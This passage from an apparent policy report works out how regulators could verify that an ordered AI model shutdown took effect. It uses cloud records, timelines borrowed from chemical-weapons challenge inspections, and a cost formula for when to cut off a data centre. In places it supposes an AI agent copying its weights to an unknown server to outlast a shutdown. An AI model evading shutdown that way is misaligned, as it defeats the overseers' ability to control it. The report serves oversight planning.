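Cloud companies can respond quickly when they want to. AWS told its customers about the suspension 36 minutes after Anthropic announced it. But pulling the records of every machine that held the weights is much harder than writing a notice, and a company that doubts its legal duty to share them will call its lawyers first. The records can arrive within hours only if the regulator and the company have already agreed on which records to send and who will send them at night. These records can justify stronger action than a failed test because they identify the machines.

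Inspectors should be able to set out before the records arrive and change destination on the way if the cloud platform's findings point elsewhere. Gaining entry may take longer than the journey, as the ICO's sixteen-day wait showed. Once inside, inspectors can disconnect a rack and seal it, which no remote check can do.

The best evidence on how long a forensic review takes comes from the July incident. According to the dates Forlini gives, Hugging Face published its detailed post-mortem 13 days after disclosing the intrusion, and OpenAI published its report 36 days after admitting responsibility. Both companies were examining systems they knew, with full access. Officials would probably need longer, especially if the developer disputed what the logs meant. They should still copy the disks on the first day.

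This order would have suited the suspension of Fable, where a few requests could have revealed a serious failure on the first evening. It would have worked poorly for OpenAI's research model, which had no public endpoint and whose last checkpoint had little traffic. For a model that runs only inside the company, officials should start with the job scheduler, preferably through an evaluator who already has access to it.

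### A timetable for inspectors

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for verification, but governments have agreed on one for a harder problem, checking for banned chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member state, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the part of the treaty's Verification Annex that sets the time limits, in hours.

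| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the host state which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of their arrival there |
| The host accepts the proposed perimeter or offers another | Within 24 hours of arrival |
| The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter | Within 36 hours of arrival |
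| The host gives access inside the perimeter | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| The inspectors finish | Within 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of returning to their base |

The 108 hours consist of 36 for reaching the site and up to 72 for arguing about its boundary. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, a host that used all its time could keep inspectors out for five days after learning where they were going. The inspection could then last another three and a half days.

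Access is much faster at many sites that the host has already declared. If the requested perimeter lies within the declared one, inspectors must reach it within 24 hours, and at most declared facilities the briefing before they enter may last no more than three hours, for a total of 27 hours instead of 108. A regulator could save a similar amount of time by having developers register their data centres and agree on the boundaries before an emergency.

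Even 27 hours is too long to leave an AI site unwatched, because an operator can restart a model in minutes. The convention partly solves this problem by monitoring the exits while the two sides are still negotiating. The equivalent for an AI site would be to record outgoing network traffic, power use and any storage devices that leave the building. Recording should begin when the developer receives the order, since 12 hours would be enough to copy out a large model over a fast connection.

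The convention lets a host cover computers and log them off before inspectors come in, to protect unrelated secrets. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still sample the air and the equipment, but at a data centre they would lose most of what they came to see. The convention does require the host to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. An AI rule could keep that principle but specify the means, such as read-only access to the job scheduler or an audit room that releases only a verdict. The convention's random selective access lets inspectors choose which buildings to enter, and an AI rule could let them choose racks in the same way.

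These hours are untested legal limits. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead requested other kinds of missions, including in Syria and the United Kingdom. The OPCW trains its staff for challenge inspections, but by May 2025, 51 states had not named the airports or other points where inspectors could enter, and 20 had not provided usable visa information. A team waiting for visas could lose the time that these limits save.

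The OPCW also depends on a government being willing to make an accusation, because its staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the head of the OPCW (2025) told member states. A national AI regulator should not need anyone else's request, and it should use its power of entry in shutdown drills so that its staff have practised before the first real visit.

### When to cut off a site before the check is finished

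Sometimes officials will suspect that a confirmation is false but need another day to prove it. They could cut off the site's network or power at once, or wait. Suppose the model does $10 million of harm each hour it runs, the check takes 24 hours, and cutting off the site costs $50 million.

If the confirmation is false, waiting allows $240 million of harm. Cutting off the site is the better choice when the chance of a false confirmation is above about 21 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected harm from waiting is $12 million, which is less than the cost of cutting off the site, but at 50 per cent it is $120 million, which is more.

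This slightly favours waiting, because officials who find that the confirmation was false will probably have to cut off the site anyway. If *p* is the chance that the confirmation is false, *h* the harm per hour, *t* the length of the check and *C* the cost of cutting off the site, waiting costs *p*(*ht* + *C*) on average and acting at once costs *C*. Acting at once is therefore better when

*p* > *C* / (*ht* + *C*).

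With these figures the threshold is 50/290, or about 17 per cent. A faster check raises it. If cloud records could resolve the question in four hours, the threshold would be 50/90, or about 56 per cent, and officials could reasonably wait even with a 50 per cent chance of a false confirmation. Preparing the cloud platform to supply records quickly may therefore prevent an unnecessary site shutdown.

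Outside tests can change the decision even sooner. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shutdown confirmations are false, and that the tests find the model running in 60 per cent of the false cases and wrongly report it running in 2 per cent of the true ones. The tests would raise 30 correct alarms and 19 mistaken ones, so after an alarm the chance that a confirmation is false rises from 5 to about 61 per cent. Officials who would have waited at two o'clock would then have good reason to act by half past. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the confirmation is false falls to about 2 per cent.

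The calculation assumes that cutting off the site stops the harm. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the surviving copies are in Oregon, shutting down that site prevents half as much expected harm, and the threshold in the simpler calculation doubles to about 42 per cent. Backup generators or damaged logs would make a power cut even less useful.

A constant hourly rate also leaves out irreversible harm. Once an agent has copied its weights to an unknown server, cutting off the original site an hour later won't remove the copy. Suppose a model that is still running has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of irreversible damage during the 24 hours. Even if the chance of a false confirmation is only 5 per cent, this adds $50 million to the expected harm, as much as cutting off the site costs. Officials will rarely have a good estimate of the probability of such damage, so for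 the most dangerous models they may reasonably set a much lower threshold than the formula gives.

But cutting off a site can also do irreversible harm. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said UK hospitals had been using Fable before Anthropic withdrew it. Cutting the power would go further, since it would also stop the permitted models in the building and any other company's work there. A hospital that had switched to one of those models could lose its service a second time. The $50 million would have to include such damage, and a death in a hospital is no easier to value in dollars than one caused by the model.

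Customers can reduce this disruption by preparing for a shutdown. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to do so. The bill before the US Congress would have CISA, when it writes its rules, consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The backup should run at another site so that one power cut doesn't stop both.

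Officials can often choose a narrower measure than cutting off the whole site, such as having the operator disconnect only the suspect pool of chips, or block its outgoing traffic while leaving a separate line open for telemetry. If that costs $5 million instead of $50 million, the threshold for a 24-hour check falls to 2 per cent, so even a weak suspicion would justify it. Developers would need to wire their sites so that an operator can isolate one pool without stopping the others.
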